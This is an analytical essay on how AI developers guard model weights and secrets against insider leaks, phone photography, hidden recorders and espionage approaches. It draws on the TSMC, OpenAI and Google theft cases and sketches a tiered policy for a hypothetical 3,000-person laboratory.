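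Developers switch off the USB ports on sensitive machines or allow only registered drives, because a thief who cannot send a terabyte over the network can try to carry it out on a drive. An absolute ban on drives may be impractical at the highest security level. The SL5 draft requires a developer to use encrypted physical media when it has to move more data between Weight Enclaves than the outgoing limit allows. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require two people for each transfer on such media, along with a record of the transfer and a check of the contents before and after. Limits on drives protect weights and large collections of code, but they don't stop someone from leaking a launch date.

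Data-loss prevention depends on recognising secrets. The simpler form scans what people send out for labels or typical patterns. At level 4, the operating system marks sensitive files, carries the mark over to every copy or extract, and blocks marked data from being written to unapproved places. Both versions can catch careless staff and people who copy documents in bulk, but neither is likely to recognise an idea that someone has reworded.

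The software also produces false alarms, which is another reason to decide first whom it should watch. Suppose 3,000 people each send 100 messages and files a day, and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. The security team will get 300 false alarms a day and soon stop reading them carefully. If the software watches only the 440 people who know the most, the team will get 44 a day, which a few people could check properly.

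Screen watermarks are faint marks, often a name or a code, that a managed computer displays over a document. If someone photographs the screen and the picture reaches a newspaper, the mark can show whose screen it was, but by then the secret is out. A leaker can still describe the document, so watermarks deter people who want to pass on proof more than people who only want to talk.

Developers can also mark a document by varying its wording. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving people slightly different versions of a sensitive document, so that a leaked passage can be traced to its source. If either of two words would work in 12 places, a developer can make 4,096 versions, enough to give everyone in a company of 3,000 a different one. If a newspaper prints only a passage with three of those places in it, the developer can narrow the suspects no further than about 375.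 Changing words is fairly harmless, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention altering training recipes and settings, which could backfire if an honest colleague trains a model using the false numbers.

Phone-free rooms protect what people say, write on whiteboards and show on screens, which the other controls do little to protect. Staff leave phones, watches and other personal electronics in lockers outside. This guards against hacked phones as well as disloyal owners. RAND describes an operation in which attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company, using four flaws that Apple did not yet know about. An attack that works on a security company's staff can also work on machine-learning researchers.

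A locker rule doesn't stop people from leaking what they remember, and somebody still has to search for a hidden recorder like the one allegedly planted at OpenAI. Level 4 includes searches on the way out and sensors for unexpected radio signals. These would catch some recorders but could miss one that only stores sound. The evidence on whether phone bans reduce leaks in practice comes mostly from outside AI.

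### A phone policy that depends on the room

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, restricts phones without banning them from the whole site. Its published policy, *Mobile Devices*, divides the site by sensitivity and gives each area its own rule.

Visitors may carry and use phones on the outer parts of Sandia's site but not in the "limited areas" farther in. Employees may bring phones into limited areas if they first switch off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. They may not use the camera there, except to unlock an approved phone by face, and may not turn the phone into a Wi-Fi hotspot or charge it from a work computer. Within limited areas, personal phones are allowed only in common areas such as corridors and break rooms. A phone that Sandia manages may go into an office, but its user has to put it in approved storage before anyone discusses classified matters. Mobile devices,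 including those Sandia owns, are banned from the most secure rooms.

Sandia treats managed phones more strictly than RAND's level 4, which lets company devices into secure areas. Sandia's approach makes more sense when the secret is a conversation, because an employer's software may make a phone harder to hack, but the phone still has a microphone. Sandia also defines a mobile device by its features, including sensors that capture sound or pictures and the ability to work without a cable. Such a rule can cover new devices without being rewritten, which is useful now that glasses and pendants can record.

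Some of the practical details are worth copying. Blue signs mark the approved storage places, and nobody may carry a phone through a forbidden area to reach one. If an AI developer's employees had to carry their phones through a secure corridor to reach the lockers, they would break this rule every time they arrived or left. Staff are also told "If in doubt, leave it out" for unclear cases.

A private company should think harder before copying the penalties. If Sandia suspects misuse, it may confiscate a personal phone, ask for the passcode, and erase or destroy the phone without compensation. Researchers who can choose between several rich employers may not accept that, and employment and privacy law may forbid it in some places. Parts of the policy also rely on people being honest. A guard can't easily tell whether the phone in someone's pocket has Bluetooth switched off, and people may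 still make calls in the corridors of a limited area.

### What AI developers do

OpenAI's arrangements are the best known. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had moved much of its technology onto computers with no outside connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked internet connections that nobody had explicitly approved. It had also expanded its use of tents. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff were supposed to check that a colleague belonged to the tent before discussing the project in a shared office. One person told the newspaper that under this system "you either had everything or nothing".

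If the former employees NDTV cited are right, people outside the tents could still read the shared code. This gap is easy to leave because one department usually writes the rules on what staff may discuss and another runs the code repository. A developer that sets up a compartment should list every place where the same secret exists, including chat channels, meeting transcripts and whatever an AI coding agent can read, and restrict access to the people on the compartment's list.

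Anthropic's terms for METR's evaluators and its limits on outgoing data show that a company can make its rules stricter or looser depending on the secret being protected, as well as on the person. Developers publish much less about what staff may do with their own phones than about network controls, so the phone rules are harder for an outsider to compare.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have many of the measures in levels 1 and 2. OpenAI's offline systems and approved-connections rule go beyond those levels. But a company can have a level-4 network and a level-2 code store, and an intruder or a careless employee can cause a leak through the weaker one.

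### The cost in speed

Thiergart and colleagues argue for strict rules because of where they expect AI research to go. If models eventually do most of the work of designing new models, a developer may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Anyone who stole that model would gain the ability to automate AI research as well as a product. Secure buildings take years to plan, and chip makers settle security features long before a chip goes on sale, so a developer that waits for the first serious theft will start too late.

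DePue objects, however, that compartments slow work down, and the complaint about having everything or nothing explains how. Research often advances when somebody in one team hears about a problem in another and recognises it. Compartments prevent some of these exchanges, and no one can list the ideas a company missed as a result. People outside a compartment may repeat an experiment that has already failed inside it. Those inside may know too much about one project and too little about the rest of the company.

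Suppose a set of rules slows all of a developer's research by 10%, so that it loses about five weeks of progress a year. Suppose also that without the rules there is a 30% chance each year that a rival steals methods worth six months of work. The expected loss from theft is 30% of 26 weeks, or nearly eight weeks. By this rough calculation, the rules save more time than they lose only if they prevent more than about two-thirds of that loss. That would be difficult, because so many leaks come through hacked accounts and publishing mistakes.

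Now suppose the same rules cover only the tenth of the research that a rival would most like to steal. If the slowdown stays within that tenth, the developer loses about half a week a year, and the rules need to prevent only about one-fifteenth of the expected loss. All these numbers are invented, and the second case slightly understates the delay, since a slow central team may hold up everyone who depends on it. A stolen method may also do more harm than a few weeks' delay if it helps somebody build a dangerous system. Even so, quite large errors would not close the gap between two-thirds and one-fifteenth, which is a reason to prefer strict rules for a few people over moderate rules for everyone.

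There are other ways to make the restrictions less disruptive. The task force plans to build the facilities early but turn on the full restrictions only when a developer decides it needs them, which leaves today's researchers mostly unaffected. Developers can also share some information with colleagues outside a compartment through summaries, provided that a named person inside has the job of writing them and does so within a day. DePue's objection is reasonable if colleagues have to wait three weeks for an answer.

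### A policy for a laboratory of 3,000 people

A hypothetical laboratory has 3,000 staff, including contractors, and sells one model while training the next. It sorts them into three tiers by what they can access.

| | Tier 1: 2,500 people | Tier 2: 440 people | Tier 3: 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can reach | Released products and ordinary company business | The design, abilities or launch date of the unreleased model, or a major deal | The weights, or the systems that decide who gets access to them |
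| Computer | Managed laptop | Managed laptop with data-loss prevention and screen watermarks | Wired computer that stays in a secure room, for work on the weights |
| Personal phone | Allowed, with a work profile for email and calendar | Allowed at the desk for private use, in a locker during project meetings | In a locker outside the secure room |
| Removable drives | Registered drives only | None without written approval | None, except for recorded transfers by two people |
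| Outgoing connections | Open, apart from known dangerous sites | Approved addresses only when using project systems | None, apart from a slow and recorded link |
| Second person's approval | Not required | To send project files outside the group | To copy weights or change anyone's access |
| Remote work | Yes | From approved places | Not for work on the weights |

Tier 2 requires the most judgement. About 350 of its members are researchers and engineers, and the other 90 work in press relations, law, finance and sales. The laboratory runs separate compartments within the tier because the 90 don't need access to code and the researchers don't need to know the terms of a deal. Membership also ends at different times. A press officer who knew only the launch date can leave the tier on launch day, when the date is no longer secret, but a researcher who knows how the model works stays because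 that information still needs protecting.

People sometimes need temporary access to systems they are normally barred from. For example, an engineer in tier 1 might have to repair the software that runs the unreleased model for internal testers. Her manager requests two days of access and gives a reason, and the head of the compartment approves it. She works on a tier-2 laptop and can see the failing component but no training documents. Her access ends automatically after two days. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend the same kind of expiring permission for administrators at level 3.

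Using the lockers takes fairly little time. If each of the 440 people attends two phone-free meetings a day and spends a minute at the locker both before and after each one, the laboratory loses about 29 hours of work a day, less than 1% of their time. The same routine for all 3,000 people would take 200 hours a day, the equivalent of 25 full-time employees. Staff will object more strongly to being out of reach, so the laboratory should put a wired telephone in every phone-free room and give the number to families and schools. It also needs a quick way to approve hearing aids and glucose monitors, many of which use Bluetooth.

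The two-person rule sets a minimum size for tier 3. Keeping two people in one secure room day and night takes 336 person-hours a week, or about ten people if each can cover 35 hours. With 60 people, the laboratory can staff one room, allow for illness and holidays, and leave most of the group free for their ordinary work. Six rooms would need all 60, so the laboratory should keep the weights in as few places as it can.

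Contractors and outside testers get the tier that matches their access and can log in only from approved computers. The policy should state that nothing in it limits legally protected reports of wrongdoing or danger. It should also say what happens when people make mistakes. Someone who accidentally brings a phone into a meeting and reports it at once should get a reminder, because a harsher response would discourage others from reporting their mistakes.

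Tier 2 will probably grow, because managers add people when a project is busy and seldom remember to remove them. Every three months, the head of each compartment should review the list of names, write down why each person still needs to be on it, and remove anyone without a reason. If the tier reaches 1,500 people, half the company will know the secret, and the laboratory will still be paying to restrict all of them.

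## Whether device bans stop leaks: secure facilities, chipmakers, Apple and AI developers

The hypothetical laboratory of 3,000 people would lose about 29 hours of work a day to its phone lockers. To judge whether that is worthwhile, its managers would need to know how many leaks a phone ban prevents, and nobody has a reliable figure. Getting one would require comparing similar workplaces with and without a ban and counting the leaks from each. The public evidence consists mostly of criminal cases, which can't show how often bans work but do show in some detail how secrets left a building and how people were caught.

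### Photographs of TSMC's screens

The Taiwanese company TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker and makes advanced chips for Nvidia and Apple. Like an AI developer's training methods, many of its most valuable secrets are knowledge of how to do something difficult. Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which supplies TSMC with equipment. He wanted TSMC to use more of his new employer's machines in its 2-nanometre manufacturing process, so he needed to know what the process required.

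In August 2023 Chen Li-ming met Wu Ping-chun, a former colleague who still worked at TSMC, in an external meeting room at the company's headquarters. Wu opened a file on his work laptop, and Chen Li-ming photographed it with his phone. In May 2025 he did much the same at the home of another TSMC employee, Ko Yi-ping, who had opened a file over a remote connection. Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft* describes both meetings, drawing on the court's account.

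Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used a colleague's password, without the colleague's knowledge, to log in to a database he had no permission to use. Between May 2024 and June 2025 he photographed confidential material from it and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Some of the material concerned the 14-angstrom process, one generation beyond 2 nanometres.

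In a separate leak case, TSMC asked Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院) to restrict who could copy the evidence. In that request, it said that it strictly controls remote connections from work computers as well as the office environment. Yet Ko could open a secret file at home with a visitor next to him.

A phone ban inside TSMC's factories and offices would not have prevented either of Chen Li-ming's meetings. He no longer worked for the company, so a rule for staff did not bind him, and neither meeting took place in an ordinary office. TSMC could have prevented the photograph at headquarters by making visitors leave their phones at reception, but Wu could then have invited him home, as Ko later did. A company can expect this displacement from one physical route to another whenever staff can open a file in more places than the ban covers. Nothing in the case suggests,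 however, that Chen Li-ming changed places because of a rule.

Restricting which files the laptop could open would have been a better remedy. If the most sensitive files had opened only on machines in a controlled room, Ko could not have shown them at home.

Screen watermarks would have been of limited help to TSMC. The photographs went to a supplier that wanted to improve its machines and had no reason to publish them, so TSMC might never have seen the marks. In Chen Wei-chieh's case, a watermark with the account holder's name would have identified the colleague whose password he had borrowed. A developer that relies on watermarks should therefore also require a second proof of identity at login, and should treat a name on a leaked picture as a starting point for an investigation.

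TSMC reported the case to prosecutors on 8 July 2025, after an internal investigation found irregularities, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). That was 23 months after the photograph at headquarters. The case is evidence that monitoring works if TSMC noticed an odd pattern of file access, but not if a colleague tipped it off. Either way, a company that has only a phone ban gets no warning when someone breaks the ban unseen.

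Few documents were taken for such a long period. 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026) puts the total obtained through Wu, Ko and a third man at a dozen or so, but it reposts a summary of other press reports, so the number is approximate at best. Chen Li-ming needed the details of a few manufacturing steps, which can be stolen without bulk copying.

It is uncertain how much harm followed. ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that TSMC said during the investigation that Tokyo Electron's subsidiary was not a competitor and that the secrets had gone no further. However, investigators found TSMC material still in the subsidiary's cloud storage, and the court convicted one of the subsidiary's employees of destroying evidence because she had deleted image files that Chen Li-ming had copied.

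Chen Li-ming received ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh six, Wu three and Ko two. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected Chen Li-ming's and Chen Wei-chieh's appeals on 30 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Sentences like these may deter TSMC's other engineers more than lockers do, but only if the engineers expect to be caught.

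Device rules can also help a company in court, even after they have failed to prevent a leak. TSMC described its controls to the court as part of its argument that its information was secret and outsiders could not easily learn it. A developer that lets everyone read its design documents on any device would have a harder time making that argument against a thief.

AI developers can also take a warning from who the buyers were. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), a Taiwanese legal article, observes that lawmakers wrote Taiwan's trade-secret laws with Chinese theft in mind, yet the two prominent cases of 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor. AI developers also have suppliers who would sell more if they knew what the next model needed. Some of those suppliers employ the developers' former staff, who still have friends at their old companies.

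### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, has pleaded not guilty to a charge of intercepting oral communications. Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined the company in July 2025. Since his arrest, prosecutors have described a much larger collection of material than the one device, but their claims have not been tested at trial.

OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September and found that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in that room often covered research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

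Alfozan had no authority to enter the conference room, which only executives and their assistants could use, according to Varona's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer To Be Released On Bond In Bugging Case* (2026). The room had no camera when the recorder was hidden there, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed him near the room half a dozen times in September. Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that on 5 October security staff found a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder. The FBI arrested him four days later.

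On these dates, OpenAI took only two days to find the device, but it may have missed earlier recording for weeks. In a court filing of 23 November, prosecutors said that Alfozan's personal computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, many of which involved possible trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that he had apparently sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded at least some to an online storage service. If prosecutors are right, a recorder installed on 28 September could have made only the last few of these recordings, so either there was another device or somebody had put this one in the room before and taken it out again.

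Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, says that the audio runs to more than 160 hours and that staff found the device during a routine check. At 32 kilobits a second, a bit rate suitable for speech, 160 hours takes up about 2.3 gigabytes, less than 1/400 of the one-terabyte weights file. Limits on outgoing data would not have caught the recordings anyway, because a person can carry a recorder out of the building without using the company's network.

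Prosecutors also say they found a photograph on Alfozan's phone of a document marked "confidential", which appears to set out the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company. A phone ban enforced by guards might have prevented the photograph if somebody took it at a desk in the office, but it wouldn't have helped if the document was open on a laptop at home, just as it couldn't have helped with Ko.

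A ban on recorders, by contrast, would not have helped, because the rules already barred Alfozan from the room. OpenAI needed to lock him out or notice when he went in. Asking the executives to leave their phones outside would not have helped either, because the device was already behind the television when they sat down.

The complaint also describes a possible source of information that did not involve phones. It alleges that Alfozan used a productivity tool to ask about the company's meeting rooms and calendars. According to Antena 3, the tool was Codex, and he repeatedly asked it about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi organisations and any related internal context, such as Slack messages. Such an assistant can weaken the protection of a phone-free room, as a stored transcript can. But it can also record what people ask, and that record may be more useful to an investigator than a sign-in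 sheet at the lockers.

His motive is in dispute. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government while he was recording. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and deny that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But a prosecutor said at a hearing on 24 November that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, Alex Tse, ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

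Motive matters less to someone designing device rules than to the court, because a tinkerer and a spy would have had to get past the same controls.

Routinely searching rooms for hidden recorders is probably the cheapest improvement. If a conference room hosts 30 hours of meetings in a five-day week, a recorder planted at a random moment will capture about 15 hours of talk on average before a weekly search finds it. Daily searches would cut that to about three hours. The searches should come at irregular times, since anyone who knows the timetable can work around it. Searchers will sometimes miss a small device, but ten minutes of searching a day in the few rooms where executives discuss unreleased models still seems well worth the money.

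### What secure facilities add

Government sites that hold military secrets have the strictest rules, but Sandia's policy doesn't show whether phone bans work. It gives instructions, with no count of leaks before and after. Governments also have good reasons to keep quiet about both their successes and their failures.

It is also hard to isolate the effect of a phone ban in such places, because they combine it with many other measures that might prevent most of the leaks. The SL5 draft for AI developers, which borrows heavily from government practice, includes several such measures. Its two-person rule and escorts would stop anyone from slipping into an empty conference room in a Red Zone to plant a recorder. It also allows no remote access to the protected network, so nobody like Ko could open a file at home for a friend to photograph.

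A facility of this kind would probably have prevented the photographs at TSMC and made the recordings at OpenAI much harder, mainly because of its escorts and lack of remote access. If it had no remote access but also no lockers, Wu could still have photographed his own screen and taken the pictures home. Ko could have done what he did in a facility that had lockers but allowed remote access.

An AI developer that copies only the lockers is therefore copying one of the cheaper parts of the arrangement, and it shouldn't expect the results of the whole. It also couldn't learn much from a secure site that had never had a leak, because it wouldn't know which measure had prevented them.

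### Bulk copying and determined people

Former Google engineer Linwei Ding is a useful comparison with TSMC because he moved files electronically. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he sent them to the cloud from his Google-issued laptop, using several steps that prosecutors said let him "evade immediate detection" (The Spokesman-Review, *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*). Google noticed when he transferred another batch to a personal account while he was in China (HuffPost, *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*). It questioned him, and within a week he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

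Ding took over 500 files in about a year on his own. Chen Li-ming got about a dozen documents in nearly two years with the help of several people. Photographing screens is laborious, so one would expect people forced to do it to take less. But the comparison doesn't show that it cuts the loss by a factor of 40 or more, because Chen Li-ming wanted material on a few manufacturing steps, while Ding wanted enough to build a computing platform.

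The table shows roughly how long it would take to copy four kinds of secret by photographing one screen every five seconds or handwriting 100 characters a minute, without breaks.

| Secret | With a phone camera | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| A training method described in 1,000 characters | 5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| A design document of 100 pages | about 8 minutes | about 33 hours |
| 500,000 lines of code | about 14 hours | about 139 days |
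| Weights of one terabyte | about 63 years | about 38,000 years |

Photographing weights would take absurdly long, even if a screen displayed them, so a phone camera is no threat to weights and banning cameras does not make them safer. At the other end of the table, a ban increases the time needed to take a method from five seconds to ten minutes, which would hardly hinder a spy. A researcher who understands the method and can remember it needs no time at all.

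Phone bans are most useful for material of intermediate length, such as long documents and code. Without a camera, a leaker would need 33 hours to copy the text by hand, which is much harder to hide than eight minutes of taking photos. Most people would give up or copy only the best pages. Handwritten notes would also be worth less to a buyer or a reporter, who would have to take the leaker's word that they were accurate. The ban helps only if staff can't view the document anywhere phones are allowed.

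All this assumes that the leaker can't simply send the file, as Ding did. If managed laptops can upload to personal accounts, staff can leak files faster that way than with a phone, so a developer should block those uploads before it spends anything on phone lockers.

While Ding was in China, another Google employee regularly scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a company building, which made him appear to be at work. A colleague could make a phone locker record wrong in the same way. If one person can put two phones in the lockers, or sign for somebody else's, the employer can't rely on the record to know where the phones are.

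### Apple and the trouble with counting arrests

Apple is the best-known example of a consumer company that tries to keep its next products secret, but its experience doesn't apply easily to AI because part of what it protects is physical. A guard at a factory can search bags for a stolen casing or an early version of a phone. An AI developer's methods and launch dates aren't physical objects, so the same search at its offices might find nothing.

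Apple also has secrets that are closer to an AI developer's, such as its work on self-driving cars. In 2018 the authorities caught a former employee trying to board a flight to Beijing with trade secrets from that work, according to The Spokesman-Review. Someone raised the alarm in time to stop him, but he already had the material, so any controls Apple had placed on copying had failed.

Arrests are a poor measure of whether a leak policy works. If a company catches ten leakers one year and twenty the next, outsiders cannot tell whether leaking doubled or the investigators improved. If the number falls, staff may have stopped leaking, or they may have switched from stealing parts and copying files to conversations that nobody can trace. A company that publicises its arrests also wants to deter other leakers, which gives it a reason to choose the most impressive figures.

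### How much weight the cases can bear

These cases are biased against bans. If a phone ban persuades an employee not to photograph a document, no court hears about it, but every leak from a workplace with a ban counts as a failure of the ban. Someone who read only court records would conclude that bans never work, even if they stopped nine attempts in ten.

The known cases are also biased in the other direction, because a photograph of a screen leaves no record on the company's network. Companies therefore probably discover fewer of these leaks than of uploads like Ding's. TSMC took nearly two years to discover a scheme that involved several of its staff, and a careful employee who acted alone, took six photographs and then resigned might never be discovered. An employer that banned phones after hearing only of uploads could still be right, because there may have been leaks by photograph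 that it had no way to know about.

The people in these cases were also unusually determined. They recruited colleagues, borrowed passwords or, if the charges against Alfozan are true, entered a room they were barred from. Most leaks by staff are probably less deliberate. For example, someone might photograph a whiteboard to finish work on the train, and the phone copies the picture to a personal online account. A ban could prevent many such accidents, because the person has no strong reason to get around it. This seems to me the best argument for phone-free rooms, though it rests on common sense rather than on any of the cases.

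In every case, something other than the phone rule exposed the people involved. Google noticed a file transfer, TSMC's internal investigation found irregularities, and OpenAI's staff searched a room and then watched who came back to it. A developer that can afford either phone lockers or good access records, but not both, should buy the records first, because they can reveal leaks by several routes, while an empty locker shows only that somebody kept a phone.

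The tiered policy for the laboratory of 3,000 needs some changes in light of these cases. It lets the 440 people in the middle tier keep phones at their desks and work remotely from approved places, so any of them could photograph a design document as Chen Li-ming did. Taking away every phone in the tier would be expensive and would not stop people from photographing documents at home. The laboratory would do better to make the few hundred pages a rival would most want readable only on fixed machines in a phone-free room, with no remote access. Visitors, including former employees, would leave their phones at reception. Researchers would sometimes have to go to the room to look something up, and they would complain, but they could do the rest of their work as before.

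## Rules on social media and contact with strangers

AI developers rely on rules about social media, clothing and conversation to cover what a phone-free reading room cannot, such as what a researcher posts in the evening or tells another parent at a playground. An employer may combine these rules in one policy, but they have three different aims: to stop staff from revealing a model, to make staff harder for spies to find, and to control what the public hears about the company. Distinguishing these aims is useful because a company can call a rule a security measure when it mainly protects the company's reputation.

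| Rule | Stops staff from revealing a model | Makes staff harder to find | Controls the company's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No posts about unreleased work | Yes | No | Slightly |
| No logos or visible badges in public | No | Yes | No |
| No employer's name on online profiles | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Privacy screens and clean whiteboards | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Training on approaches by strangers | Yes | No | No |
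| Company approval before talking to reporters | Yes | No | Yes |
| No criticism of the company | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on publicity before a share sale | Slightly | No | Yes |

The following account of current practice comes mostly from press reports about staff training, not from written policies, so the rules' exact wording, exceptions and penalties are uncertain.

### Logos and badges

OpenAI asks its staff not to wear clothing with the company's logo outside the office. According to World Journal, Anthropic has almost entirely banned staff from using logo merchandise and has reminded them to hide their badges when they leave the building.

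A stranger can learn where someone works from a company logo on a T-shirt, but nothing about the next model. Hiding the logo mainly hinders opportunists, such as an eavesdropper choosing which café table to sit beside. It does little against a spy who has already found an employee's name and job title on a networking site.

OpenAI's logo also became a weaker clue to who works there in July 2026, when the company opened its staff merchandise shop to the public (Quartz, 2026). Anyone can now buy the $40 T-shirt. If 100 employees and 900 customers wore one around San Francisco, a spy who approached a wearer at random would find an employee one time in ten. The spy would find none if every employee followed the rule.

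The rule is also meant to protect staff from violence. In April 2026 a man followed an employee through Anthropic's front door and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed", according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. The same month, attackers threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home and, two days later, fired shots outside it. Liferaft, which sells social media threat monitoring, counted seven times as many threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February, though the number fell somewhat in June. The company has a commercial interest in these figures, and most online threats presumably lead to nothing.

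Hiding a company logo may protect a junior engineer on a train, though it can't protect Sam Altman, who is widely recognised. A company that wants staff to follow the rule should probably give them this reason first, because they benefit themselves.

### Training against approaches

In one story from OpenAI's training, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually asks about the employee's work. *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, describes this as one of the scenarios that OpenAI has presented to staff, but World Journal retells it as something that happened. The story is therefore poor evidence of how often spies approach employees this way.

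The trainers also warn about people who offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce employees. According to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*, they describe a US diplomat in Russia who turned away a blonde woman with champagne, then a redheaded woman and then a young man, all sent by spies. If spies keep trying after a refusal, an employee should report the first approach even if nothing came of it. Staff at Anthropic and Google have had similar warnings. In 2025 Anthropic also announced a programme to encourage staff to report risks internally, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*.

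Training is worthwhile because a skilled questioner rarely asks for a secret directly. A parent at the playground might ask whether an employee can come on a camping trip in May. The reply "No, work is impossible until June" sounds like small talk, but it reveals roughly when a project will finish. Staff need to prepare and practise a dull answer to such questions.

OpenAI also tells staff to use privacy screens on phones and laptops on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case a spy has recruited cleaners or kitchen staff. A privacy screen darkens the display for anyone looking from the side, but not for someone directly behind the user. The German news agency dpa gives the same reason for the whiteboard rule in a report carried by Rhein-Zeitung (2026), but dpa and NDTV both rely on the Wall Street Journal, so neither independently confirms it.

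Nobody has published figures on whether this training prevents leaks. Suppose spies approach ten employees of the hypothetical laboratory of 3,000 in a year, and trained staff report eight of those approaches along with 300 innocent strangers. The security team could easily look into the resulting reports, which would average just over one per working day. Another drawback is that the innocent strangers' names end up in a file, and staff may be quicker to report a stranger with a foreign accent.

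How many spies there are is a matter of opinion. Randy Watt, whose firm carries out threat assessments for companies, told the Journal that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there". Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, says he is 90% certain that spies have already got into the big laboratories, according to NDTV. Neither gave a count to support his guess. Watt also said, more usefully for writing rules, that hostile outsiders may look for personal secrets to use for blackmail. An employee's posts about debts or a failing marriage could therefore help a spy even if they don't mention AI. An employer can warn staff about this, but forbidding the posts would go much too far.

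The developers have hired people who know how spies work. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Financial Times article, reports that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, in which they watch its own staff. These hires should be good at recognising an approach by a spy. They may also bring habits from agencies whose staff accepted far more secrecy than university-trained researchers expect.

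### Applicants under false names

A spy who gets a job at the company does not need to approach its staff as a stranger. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

The sentence about false identities in Anthropic's IPO filing deserves more weight than the other risk warnings because it describes something that has happened, while most risk warnings describe what could happen. Companies that are about to sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages is about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Constantin gives no figure for how many people applied under false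 identities and doesn't say whether Anthropic hired any.

Someone who uses a false name isn't necessarily a spy. Hindustan Times reports that in April 2026 a man who had applied to Anthropic under a fake name allegedly made online threats against its employees' children. He accused the company of stealing his work, and later said he had no real wish to hurt anyone.

Social media rules help only a little against applicants who invent a career. Such an applicant can copy convincing details from employees' public profiles, and can befriend an employee online to get a recommendation. The laboratory should accept recommendations only from people who have worked with the applicant, and should check identity documents in person before giving a new employee any access.

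### How harmless posts add up

Posts by several people can together reveal a secret model, even if each post seems harmless. This is more common than an outright announcement, which is rare, and harder to prevent. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory is preparing a model that listens to doctors and patients and writes the medical notes. An analyst at a rival company thinks the next model could specialise in any of 20 fields and launch in any of the next 52 weeks, giving 1,040 possibilities. The analyst then reads four posts.

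| Post | Possibilities left by this post alone | Possibilities left after adding it to the posts above |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter seeks people who have worked with confidential records, which fits 4 fields | 208 | 208 |
| A researcher adds "speech" to her profile, which fits 5 fields, only one of them on the recruiter's list | 260 | 52 |
| An engineer writes that he can finally take a holiday in June, which suggests a launch in the 8 weeks before | 160 | 8 |
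| A press officer's exercise app shows a run around a conference centre in Chicago | 1,040 | 1 |

The run means nothing by itself, since people visit Chicago for many reasons. But the analyst now expects a medical model within eight weeks, and that centre will host a large medical conference during that time. The press officer has gone to look at the hall.

The analyst could still be wrong, because the engineer may have chosen June for personal reasons. But even an unconfirmed guess is useful if it is a good one. A reporter who has guessed the field and the week can ask a member of staff to confirm them, which is much easier than getting someone to volunteer a secret.

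A ban on "posting confidential information" wouldn't have helped, because no individual broke an obvious rule. The laboratory could instead ask the 440 people in its middle tier not to change their job descriptions during a project and to post about work trips only after they return. Recruiters could use the same general wording in every advertisement. However, a sudden silence can also be a clue, and the analyst will notice if 40 speech researchers delete their profiles in the same week.

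Twice a year, the laboratory could also give someone with no inside knowledge two days to work out its next launch from public posts. If the person succeeds, the laboratory will know which posts revealed the launch; otherwise, it can leave its staff alone.

### The company's public message

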